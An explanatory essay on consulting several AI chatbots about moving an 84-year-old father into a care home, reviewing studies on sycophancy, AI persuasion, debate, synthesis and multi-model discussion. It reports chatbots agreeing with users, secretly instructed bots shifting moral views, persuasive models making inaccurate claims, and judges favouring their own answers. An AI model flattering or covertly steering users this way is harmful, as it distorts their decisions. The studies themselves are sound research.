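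A majority vote would make the problem worse. Suppose the daughter first says she favours the care home, and each of three chatbots independently sides with her 72% of the time, roughly the rate at which Naveed and Fain's default model agreed with users on its benchmark. At least two of the three will then side with her 81% of the time. Condorcet's arithmetic applies again, but here it amplifies the models' tendency to agree with her rather than to be right. If each chatbot sided with her 55% of the time, the rate for the accuracy-first version, the majority would do so only about 57% of the time.

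Even so, three sycophantic chatbots may expose her to more dissent than one. At the 72% rate, a single chatbot would disagree with her 28% of the time, while at least one of three would disagree 63% of the time. The advantage would be smaller if all three tended to agree with her on the same questions. But someone who relies on one agreeable chatbot already hears little dissent, so she risks little by asking two more and has a fair chance of hearing an objection she would otherwise have missed.

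## Does an opposing answer make people think harder or leave them confused?

An objection may make the daughter reconsider the reasons for her choice, or it may only leave her less sure. To judge either effect, we need to know how a single chatbot affects people's views when nothing contradicts it. The single-model experiments below used real models and mostly value questions. The evidence on opposing answers fits her case less well, because the main experiment with two AIs used factual claims and most of the research on confusion did not involve AI.

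### One model with no opposition

A chatbot's advice can change what people think is right, even without giving reasons. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, studied 1,269 people's answers to the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a stranger onto the tracks would stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Before answering, everyone read a short exchange in which an adviser favoured or opposed sacrificing one life to save five. The same words were attributed to ChatGPT for some people and to a "moral advisor" for others. Half the versions left out the supporting argument.

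| Advice | Thought pushing was right, if the adviser favoured it | Thought pushing was right, if the adviser opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, verdict only | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, verdict only | 78% | 19% |

Giving reasons with the advice made no significant difference for either adviser. Krügel and his co-authors suggest that people accept advice on a dilemma because it offers an easy way out of a painful choice. If so, conflicting advice removes that escape. A person with one verdict for pushing and one against still has to choose, although she may not think carefully about it.

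The effect of a single piece of advice is smaller than the table may suggest, because each gap combines the effects of two opposite verdicts, and no group answered without advice to provide a baseline. The researchers also dropped people who misremembered the adviser or the advice, so those who remained had probably paid the most attention to the advice. The exchanges date from December 2022, and ChatGPT later stopped taking sides on this dilemma.

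*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such changes last. Participants were 53 people, mostly in their early twenties, who rated on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral matters. The first chatbot argued for leniency when a participant's rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5.

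The chatbot seemed to persuade people in both directions. When it argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and two weeks later it was 4.7. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and two weeks later it was 6.8. Both changes lasted the two weeks. Teng and colleagues say they grew stronger, but the further movement was not statistically significant in either direction.

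The design is also a problem because people who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time, whatever happens in between, and this chatbot always pushed towards the middle. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI also argued against most people's starting views, and says that before-and-after changes there are not a clean measure of persuasion. The average rating in Teng's control condition stayed close to 5.4, but high and low ratings could both have moved towards the middle without changing that average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. The chatbot quite likely had some lasting effect, but 53 people are too few to show how large it was.

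Politically slanted models can move people against their own party's usual positions. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without telling them about any slant. In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. Democrats who talked with the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked with the liberal version cut public safety by an average of 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

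Participants also gave opinions on little-known topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Democrats who used the conservative version became more favourable to conservative policies than those who used the neutral one, and Republicans who used the liberal version became less favourable to them. The liberal version did not raise support for policies that liberals usually favour any more than the neutral one did, possibly because the neutral version also moved both parties in that direction. Fisher and colleagues measured opinions only right after the conversation and used one model, which is now old.

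The chatbots on the daughter's phone have no instructions to win her over, and this seems to matter a great deal. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 1,523 Americans consider proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, most of them after a three-minute conversation with a model. Some models were told to argue one side. Others were told only to stay on topic, but the researchers had picked them because they leaned left or right on that issue in earlier tests. The models told to argue moved people towards their side by 10.6 percentage points more than the others did. The others had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to count as meaningful.

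This seems to conflict with the footbridge experiment, where nobody had told ChatGPT which side to take either. But in that experiment ChatGPT gave a plain verdict on an unusual dilemma, while the natural conversations were about familiar policies on which many people already had a view. The daughter's case resembles both, because she is half decided but is asking for a recommendation, and a confident one could well sway her.

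### When a second model argues back

A second answer that contradicts the first could affect a person in three ways. The two answers could cancel out, leaving the person with their original view. The person could reason better because each answer raises points the other left out. Or they could move towards the more persuasive answer, whether or not it is right. Studies that measure only whether opinions changed can't distinguish these effects.

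In political science, a frame is a presentation of an issue that stresses one consideration over others. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, Sniderman and Theriault (2004) asked Americans about government spending on the poor. One frame stressed giving poor people a chance to get ahead, and another stressed higher taxes. Each frame alone drew people towards its side. People who heard both were more likely to answer in line with their own general political principles.

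That result is encouraging for value questions, and it suggests the two frames did more than cancel each other out. If they had only cancelled, people's answers might not have become more consistent with their principles. But an answer can fit a person's general politics without being a considered judgment, since those politics may themselves need reexamining.

Chong and Druckman (2007) reached a more worrying result in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*. They had other people rate arguments for strength, then showed participants combinations of them on issues such as limits on urban growth. Two strong opposing arguments roughly offset each other. When a strong argument was paired with a weak opposing one, the strong one had more influence on people's opinions, and the weak one sometimes pushed people further from the side it supported. Strength here meant how persuasive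 people found an argument, not whether it was sound.

Aldahoul and colleagues ran a version of this test with AI. In one condition, a model presented both sides of the proposal, and people who talked with it gave much the same answers on average as people who had no conversation. The two sides may have cancelled out, but an unchanged average could also hide people moving in opposite directions. This condition also used a single model giving a balanced account, and the daughter might react differently to two models that each recommend something.

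Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, showed people two AIs on opposite sides, although on factual questions. The 68 participants, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged whether claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o debated the claim over three rounds, and the participant could question them. In others, a single copy argued for one answer, chosen at random. All the AIs had reference sources to cite.

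People were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, up from 63.2% before it. After hearing a single adviser, they were right 60.0% of the time, down from 61.4%.

| What people heard | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI, arguing for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| One AI, arguing for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |
| Two AIs, one on each side | 63% | 70% |

An opposing adviser mostly protected people from being persuaded of a wrong answer. Participants with mainstream views needed this protection more. When a single adviser argued against their correct answer, they kept it only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. Debate beat a single adviser by 15 points in the mainstream group but by only about 5 points among sceptics, and that smaller gap could be chance.

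After debates, accuracy rose above its starting level of about 63%, so the two AIs did not simply cancel each other's influence. People also changed their answers less often than after hearing one adviser, so the changes they did make were better chosen. Their confidence was more accurate too. Rahman and colleagues scored it by squared error, where lower is better and always reporting 50% confidence would score 0.25. People scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing one adviser.

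This experiment is the best evidence that opposing AIs can improve people's reasoning, but the result may not apply to value questions such as what a child owes a parent. A true claim about masks usually has better sources behind it, which gives the debater defending it an advantage. Nothing comparable ensures that the better moral argument will sound better. The debates also contained more material than the single-adviser sessions and always included a debater arguing for the truth. No similar experiment seems to have tested people's judgment on a value question.

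Without that advantage for the truth, people may side with the more persuasive model, and persuasiveness can depend on features that have little to do with being right. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with human persuaders, including champion debaters, in conversations about British policy. On a scale of 0 to 100, the models moved people's agreement 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In one study, the models' replies averaged 294 words and the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited a model to replies of human length at human speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it, and 4.2 points less persuasive than an unrestricted model.

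Suppose the respect answer were long and full of facts and the safety answer were short. In the experiment, models that made a full-length case moved opinion roughly 14 points, and models that made a short one moved it roughly 10. If opposing effects simply subtracted, the daughter would end up about 4 points closer to the longer answer. The subtraction is a guess, because each conversation in the experiment had only one persuader. Unlike the daughter's models, those in the experiment were also instructed to persuade.

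An answer with more information isn't always more accurate, either. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and checked over 466,000 of the models' claims. Training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The daughter could therefore be misled if she follows the answer that gives the most facts.

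Disagreement might still help people by making them suspicious of both answers. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that a short message saying a model was biased against the person's own party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. A second model's objection could work like that warning, though most of the effect remained even with the warning. Merely noticing a slant may not be enough to resist it. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, about half the people who used a slanted model recognized the slant, and their opinions seemed to shift about as much as those of the people who didn't, though the study was too small to be sure.

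### Confusion, distrust and delay

The classic evidence that conflict makes people put off decisions comes from choices between options, without advisers. In *Choice under Conflict*, Tversky and Shafir (1992) argued that people are more likely to delay or look for alternatives when their options are hard to rank. They found that people sometimes deferred more when they had two options with different advantages than when they had only one of them, or when one option was clearly better. The first result contradicts a simple theory of choice, in which adding an option should never make someone less willing to choose, since they can ignore it.

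By analogy, the daughter might have acted on the safety answer if it had been the only one, but done nothing after also reading the respect answer. However, *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* reports 40 direct and conceptual replications, with 26,703 participants in total, whose results cast doubt on whether the earlier findings can be reproduced. Conflict may still make people delay in some circumstances, but it isn't safe to assume that a split panel will stop its user from deciding. Tsuchiya and Baba offer more direct evidence, since their participants hesitated after three-to-two splits, but this hesitation was a reluctance to change an answer, and participants were required to give an answer.

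Contradictory advice may also damage trust in advice generally. For *Associations between conflicting nutrition information, nutrition confusion and backlash*, Vijaykumar, McNeill and Simpson (2021) surveyed 676 people in the UK. Nearly 40% had come across some or a lot of conflicting nutrition advice. Those who had seen more of it on television and in online news were more confused about nutrition. Those who had heard more of it from health professionals showed more backlash, meaning irritation with nutrition advice and distrust of it. Those who had seen more of it on social media and health websites showed less backlash.

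One possible reason is that people expect disagreement from strangers online but not from doctors. If so, their reactions to chatbots will depend on whether they think chatbots are more like strangers online or doctors. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't show whether conflict caused distrust or whether distrustful people noticed more conflict. In focus groups for *Why would I need more?*, a study of British views on protein, older people blamed contradictory advice for their distrust. A 75-year-old woman complained that experts recommend a food and then warn a year later that it is deadly. Some participants had lost interest in learning about nutrition.

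That kind of distrust is more dangerous than confusion about one answer, because it can spread to advice that nobody has contradicted. If three chatbots disagree about a father's rights, his daughter could be less willing to believe them when they all correctly tell her that loose rugs are a hazard.

Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* describes a closer case, an experiment on second opinions from AI. In it, 135 American adults had a short online therapy session about everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, and an AI assistant called CareBot then agreed or disagreed. People found the doctor's assessment more credible when CareBot agreed, and thought the medical question more uncertain and the doctor lazier when it disagreed.

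These effects appeared only among people who found Dr. Alex human-like. Uncertainty increased especially strongly among people who believed that machines are more accurate and objective than humans. The experiment shows that one contradiction from an AI can lower people's opinion of another adviser's effort as well as their confidence in the advice. It measured impressions, not whether anyone turned down useful therapy. The extra uncertainty may also have been reasonable, since disagreement between competent advisers is usually a reason to be less confident.

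### Losing the ability to say "I don't know"

A clear answer can do harm by ending doubt too early, so being left confused is not always worse. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult a language model. The researchers chose the questions and the model so that its answers would nearly always be wrong.

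In the first experiment, people without AI withheld an answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult the model. In a replication with prepared AI answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. The advice had much the same effect when it appeared unrequested, as summaries in search engines do. In the experiment that also measured confidence, people who could consult the AI answered 10% of the questions correctly and had an average confidence of 76 out of 100, while people without AI answered 28% correctly and had an average confidence of 30.

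Small payments helped a little. People in some groups gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and lost nothing for declining. In the experiment that measured confidence, those without AI were right 33% of the time, wrong 46% of the time and declined 21% of the time, so they lost about 1.3 cents a question. Those with AI were right 17% of the time and declined only 2% of the time, so they lost about 6.4 cents a question. In the two later experiments, which reminded people of the payments before every question, people with AI declined 7% or 8% of the time, which was more often than without payment but far less often than people without AI.

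Marcoccia and colleagues point out that a web search may turn up conflicting sources, which could make a person pause, while a chatbot gives a single decisive answer. By this reasoning, a second chatbot could restore some of that doubt. If one model answers that the turtle is green and another that it is brown, the user has an obvious reason to think at least one answer is a guess. But no one in the five experiments saw conflicting advice. Two fluent answers might also lead the user to choose between green and brown without ever considering declining to answer. If both models gave the same made-up colour, a second opinion would make matters worse.

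It is easy to say "I don't know" about film trivia, because nothing depends on the answer. The daughter can't decline to answer in the same way, since doing nothing keeps her father at home without help. She could, however, remain unsure whether it is ever right to override his refusal and still order an alarm this afternoon. The experiments on deferral measured whether people put off a choice, while Marcoccia and colleagues measured whether people committed to a belief, so a split panel could make someone slower to believe without making her slower to act.

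### When more doubt is a gain

Whether extra doubt helps depends partly on how uncertain the question is. Suppose a contradictory answer lowers someone's confidence in a factual claim from 90% to 50%. If the claim is 95% likely given the evidence, the expected squared error of her confidence rises from 0.05 to 0.25. If it is 50% likely, the error falls from 0.41 to 0.25.

Value questions have no outcomes from which to calculate such a score, but the same reasoning applies to the strength of each side's case. If one chatbot tells the daughter that of course she must move her father, and she believes it without hesitation, a competent opposing answer will probably bring her confidence closer to what the arguments support. If another chatbot defends taking his savings for herself, a fluent argument alone shouldn't much reduce her confidence that this would be wrong.

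The COVID-19 experiment gives an idea of how much an opposing answer can reduce accuracy on questions with a settled answer. People who heard only an AI arguing for the truth did about 14 points better than those who heard a debate, while people who heard only the false side did about 33 points worse. If people responded to advisers as they did there, a single adviser would have to be right about 70% of the time to do as well as a debate. Many chatbots are more reliable than that on well-documented facts, so presenting an opposing answer to every such fact would probably mislead more people than it protected. Independent chatbots don't disagree on purpose, though, so a panel of them will often agree on a well-established fact.

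Urgency also matters, because doubt can lead people to wait when waiting is dangerous. Suppose the father takes blood thinners and hits his head in a fall. One chatbot tells his daughter to get him emergency care, and another tells her to watch him overnight. She should get him help at once, even if she thinks the second chatbot is probably right, because an unnecessary trip to hospital would take up an evening, while a missed bleed in the brain could kill him.

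The move to a care home is different because it may be hard to reverse, particularly if the family sells his house to pay for it, and it seldom has to happen this week. The doubt has probably been useful if conflicting answers lead her to delay the sale while she arranges a trial stay or talks to her brother. But if they lead her to close the apps and arrange nothing, her father is still alone in the house, where he could fall without anyone knowing.

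## How should several answers be shown and used?

The daughter's three main options are to read several models' answers side by side, to have another model merge them into one answer (a synthesis), and to let the models discuss the question before they answer. The main experiments below measured how real models behaved on value questions, but not whether people made better decisions as a result.

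### What the products do

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, launched a feature called Model Council on February 5, 2026, as reported in Analytics Insight's *Perplexity Rolls Out Model Council to Compare AI Answers and Improve Trust*. According to Castellano's help page, *What is Model Council?*, the feature sends a question to three models at once, and users can choose which three. A "synthesizer" model then reads their answers and writes a combined one that shows where they agree and differ. The feature works only on the web and comes only with Perplexity's Max plans, which cost an individual $200 a month.

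Castellano recommends it for complex decisions such as career moves, and advises users to "move forward with confidence" when the models agree. That advice is too strong for value questions, where models may agree only because they share a leaning.

Microsoft uses the same name for a feature of Researcher, the part of its Copilot assistant that writes long reports for work. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) explains that one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI each write a complete report. A judge model then summarizes where the reports agree, where they differ and what each adds that the other doesn't. The reader gets both reports along with the summary, but has no majority to follow because there are only two.

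Microsoft released this version as a preview in March 2026. According to Microsoft's *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)* (2026), it is open only to organizations in an early-access programme that have a paid licence and an administrator who allows Anthropic's models. Microsoft's product roadmap (2026) first listed the general release for July, then for December. The daughter could probably use it only through an employer, and she may not want information about her father's falls on her work account.

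The announcement gives no test results for Council. It does give them for a different feature, Critique, in which one model drafts a report and another reviews it. Critique scored 7 points higher than the best earlier system on 100 research tasks, but a good score on research tasks would be weak evidence of the quality of advice on a father's refusal. For most people, the practical way to see answers side by side is to open three free chatbots in separate tabs.

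### What a synthesis can hide

Reading a synthesis takes less effort than reading three separate answers, but the synthesis can differ from all three. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) distinguishes a selector, which picks one of the existing answers, from a program that writes a new answer based on several.

Engineers often want to merge several models' answers into one. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) reproduces a widely used prompt for the model that does the merging, which warns that some of the answers may be "biased or incorrect" and asks for a refined answer instead of a copy. This gives the model a chance to drop mistakes on a factual question, but on a value question it has to decide which moral views count as biased.

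Suppose it receives the safety answer, the respect answer and the waiting answer, and recommends a six-week trial stay in a care home, which none of the three answers included. The trial may be a good idea, but it still means moving the father against his will, which the respect answer rules out. Because the recommendation looks like common ground, the daughter might not notice that it needs its own justification.

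A synthesis can also lose a reason that only one adviser gave. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models summarized people's opinions on public questions. For two of the questions, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions each and asked people whether their view differed from most Americans'. A program trained on human ratings scored how well each summary captured each opinion, from 0 to 1. Summaries scored lower on the opinions of people who thought their view was unusual, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes life. Random groups of opinions differed by at most 0.002, so the gap is small but real. Three answers are much easier to cover than 1,000 opinions, so a model that merges them may do better for the daughter. But if only one of her models mentions her promise to her father, a short summary could easily leave it out.

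If the daughter asks one of the chatbots to merge all three answers, it may also favour its own. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports that two of Meta's Llama models, when judging summaries of news articles, preferred the ones they had written. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that some models rated a breakthrough in AI as more likely when a post tagged their own maker than when it tagged a rival, while Gemini did the opposite. Neither result concerns moral advice, but both are reasons to doubt that a chatbot would merge the answers neutrally.

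Microsoft's format is safer in this respect because the reader can check the summary against the full reports. The daughter can get something similar for free by asking a chatbot to list every reason in the three answers, note which answer each came from, and make no recommendation. She should read the answers first, because she may never read them once she has the list.

### What happens when models discuss

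Discussion between models could help if each pointed out something the others had missed. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, tested this on 1,000 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose the dilemmas that divided commenters most. The models worked in pairs, and each first gave its verdict separately. If the two disagreed, each saw the other's answer and could revise its own, for up to four rounds in all. The models were instructed to change their verdicts if necessary, but not just to reach agreement.

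| Pair | Disagreed at first | Still disagreed at the end | How often each model changed its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 33.9% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.0% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.4% | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

Discussion removed most of the disagreement, but when GPT-4.1 took part, this was mainly because the other model changed its verdict. GPT-4.1 changed its own in only six of its 1,000 discussions with Gemini, so when the two initially disagreed and then reached agreement, they nearly always settled on GPT-4.1's original verdict. GPT-4.1 was also the most lenient of the three models, clearing the person asking of blame in about 80% of dilemmas before any discussion, compared with about half for Gemini. Someone who saw only the final verdict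 would have mistaken GPT-4.1's lenient opinion for a joint conclusion.

The models' reasons also converged. When a pair disagreed at first but agreed by the end, the overlap between the values they cited rose by 30% to 60%. A person who wants to hear different reasons would therefore learn more from the first round than from the last.

Taking turns changed the results again. When GPT-4.1 was shown Claude's verdict before giving its own, the two agreed immediately almost 90% of the time, compared with 66% when they answered separately. When Claude answered second, they agreed only about 40% of the time. With all three models taking turns, they reached agreement on virtually every dilemma. The diary participant who pasted Claude's answer into ChatGPT did something similar. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each discussion only once, and current models may behave differently from these older ones.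 Still, agreement is weak evidence when it depends this much on which model answers first.

Discussion can change a verdict even when the participants start out identical. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had two or three copies of the same model discuss a moral dilemma for six rounds and try to agree on a judgment, then compared the ratings with those the model gave alone. In dilemmas where someone directly harms one person to help others, as in the footbridge dilemma, all six models found the harm more acceptable after discussion, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Overall, discussion raised the odds of a higher rating by about 80%. It made no significant difference when the harm was indirect, as when someone diverts a trolley with a switch.

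Human groups shift in the same direction, so this isn't necessarily a malfunction. But copies of one model have no separate knowledge or values to pool, which suggests that the shift came from the discussion itself. Keshmirian and colleagues didn't test groups of different models. The daughter's decision also differs from sacrificing one person for several, although it comes closer to that if the models start weighing her sleep, marriage and children against one man's wishes.

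In the COVID-19 debates, the two AIs had to keep defending opposite answers instead of talking until they agreed. If the daughter wants the models to discuss her question, she should probably assign each one a side and judge the arguments herself.

Models also respond to who is said to have given an answer. Bajaj and Tiganj (*Who Do LLMs Trust?*, 2026) told four models that a group of friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer to a yes-or-no question, without giving the group's reasons. On moral questions, when nine "experts" gave the answer scored as wrong, the models gave it too 64% of the time, compared with 39% for nine "other language models" and about the same for nine friends.

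Much of that 39% may not be influence, since the models got between 13% and 38% of the moral questions wrong when nobody had told them anything. But the 25-point gap between experts and language models comes from the label alone. When one expert and one language model disagreed on a moral question, the models rarely changed their answers, but 81% of the changes they made were towards the expert. When a friend replaced the expert, only 28% of the changes were towards the friend.

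So if the daughter mentions that her father's doctor thinks he should move, a chatbot may also favor the move, although whether to override his refusal is not a medical question. Her brother's opinion would probably influence the chatbot less, even if he knows their father better than the doctor does.

### The care-home decision, step by step

These results favour showing separate answers, at least at first. The daughter could use these answers in seven steps. For most of the steps, there is evidence that the harm they are meant to prevent exists, but not that they prevent it. No experiment tested the whole procedure on people.

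| Step | Harm it addresses | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Write down your own view | Being swept along without noticing | Follows from theory |
| Ask each model separately, in neutral words | Sycophancy, and models copying one another | Tested on models, with moral questions |
| Hide the models' names | Choosing an answer by its brand | Harm tested on people, with factual questions |
| Read reasons before verdicts | Conformity pressure | Harm tested on people, with social issues |
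| Separate disputed facts from disputed values | Counting votes on a muddled question | Follows from theory |
| Check the facts elsewhere | Correlated error | Harm tested on models, with factual questions |
| State what would change your mind | Asking until one agrees, and endless delay | Follows from theory |

Before opening any app, the daughter writes down what she would do today, how sure she is and why. She might write, "Care home, about 60% sure, because I lie awake listening for the phone." Experiments on AI advice often have people answer first too, but only as a baseline, so they don't show that answering first helps. Answering first could do harm if she then defends what she wrote. Recording her reason and how sure she is should make that less likely than recording only her choice.

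She then sends the same message to each chatbot in a new conversation. Neutral wording doesn't mean leaving out everything personal. Her tiredness and her promise both matter to the decision, so she should include both and leave out which way she is leaning. She could write:

"My father is 84, lives alone and has fallen twice since the spring. He manages his own money and says he will not go into a care home. I once promised him he would never have to. I do most of the caring and I am exhausted. What are the strongest reasons for and against moving him, and for any other option? Please put your recommendation at the end."

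The message should include the doctor's findings, such as poor balance, but not the doctor's opinion about the move. Stored memories and custom instructions can carry over into a new conversation, so she should turn those features off where she can. This step has the best support of the seven, because wording, pressure and earlier answers have changed models' moral verdicts in tests. Those tests don't show how much asking neutrally improves a person's decisions.

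The daughter would find it hard to hide the models' names from herself, but her brother could do it for her. He could copy the three answers into one document, remove the names, shuffle the answers and move the recommendations to the last page. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) describes a similar design in which models rank one another's answers without names before a "chairman" model writes the final one. The main evidence for hiding names from people is the experiment in which they chose fact-checking bots by political outlook. On a factual question, hiding the names could remove useful information about which model is more reliable. The daughter loses little, because she has no record of which model is more reliable on what a child owes a parent.

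She reads the reasons first and marks any she hadn't thought of. One answer might include the risk that her own health could fail before his does. Most of the other reasons will probably appear in all three answers, and she should count each of them once. She should also consider what all three leave out, or have her brother do so, because models tend to omit the same things. She turns to the last page only after that. This order is meant to reduce the influence that numbers had in the experiment on social issues, though that experiment didn't test whether reading the reasons first would have reduced it.

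Next she asks each model which facts would change its recommendation. Suppose the safety answer depends on staff finding him quickly after a fall, and the waiting answer depends on help at home starting within a month. The respect answer would stay the same in either case. She now has two facts to check and one value question: whether his refusal settles the matter as long as he understands the risk. A model may be wrong about what would change its answer, but she can test this by asking again in a new conversation with that fact changed.

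To check the two facts, she asks the care home how many staff work at night and how they notice a fall, and asks the local authority or a home-care agency how soon visits could start. A fourth chatbot would be a poor substitute, since models often choose the same wrong answer. If home care couldn't start for four months, the answer that favoured waiting would be much less appealing, even if it was well argued.

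Finally, she writes down what she will do and what would change her mind. She might decide to order the alarm, arrange daily visits and review the plan in three months, or sooner if he falls and can't get up or starts leaving the gas on. This lets her act while she is still unsure. It also makes it harder to keep asking chatbots until she gets an answer in favor of the care home, because another verdict isn't on her list of things that would change the plan. If the plan differs from her first note, she should be able to name the fact or reason that changed it. If she can only point out that two of the three answers were against the move, she should look at the reasons again.

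### What it costs, and when to ask someone else

Asking the models and reading their answers might take an hour, and the phone calls could take several days. The daughter would also be giving three companies details of her father's health. Few people are likely to do all of this. If she had only twenty minutes, she would probably do best to write down her own view, ask two models the same neutral question, and find out the one fact most likely to change her decision. She would drop the third model first because leading models give such similar reasons.

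One model is enough for many parts of the problem. It can explain what a home-care assessment involves, draft an email to the care home, or help her choose an alarm that she can return if it doesn't suit him. For a well-documented fact, she would gain more from opening the source than from asking more models. One model can also set out the main arguments on each side of a value question, which may be all she needs if she already knows how she weighs them. But if she asks only one, she won't find out whether another would have weighed them differently.

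For some parts of the decision, any number of models would be worse than one person who knows the situation. A doctor can examine the father to find out why he is falling, and talk to him to judge whether he understands the risk. The friend who moved a parent last year can describe the first month and may remember what she wishes she had known. The daughter's brother can say whether he would take two nights a week, which might relieve her exhaustion more than any argument about duty.

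All three models have only her account of what her father wants, and that account may amount to one sentence he said in anger. She could ask him what he dreads about a care home and what help he would accept to stay out of one. A fear of losing his garden would suggest a different plan than a fear of dying among strangers.
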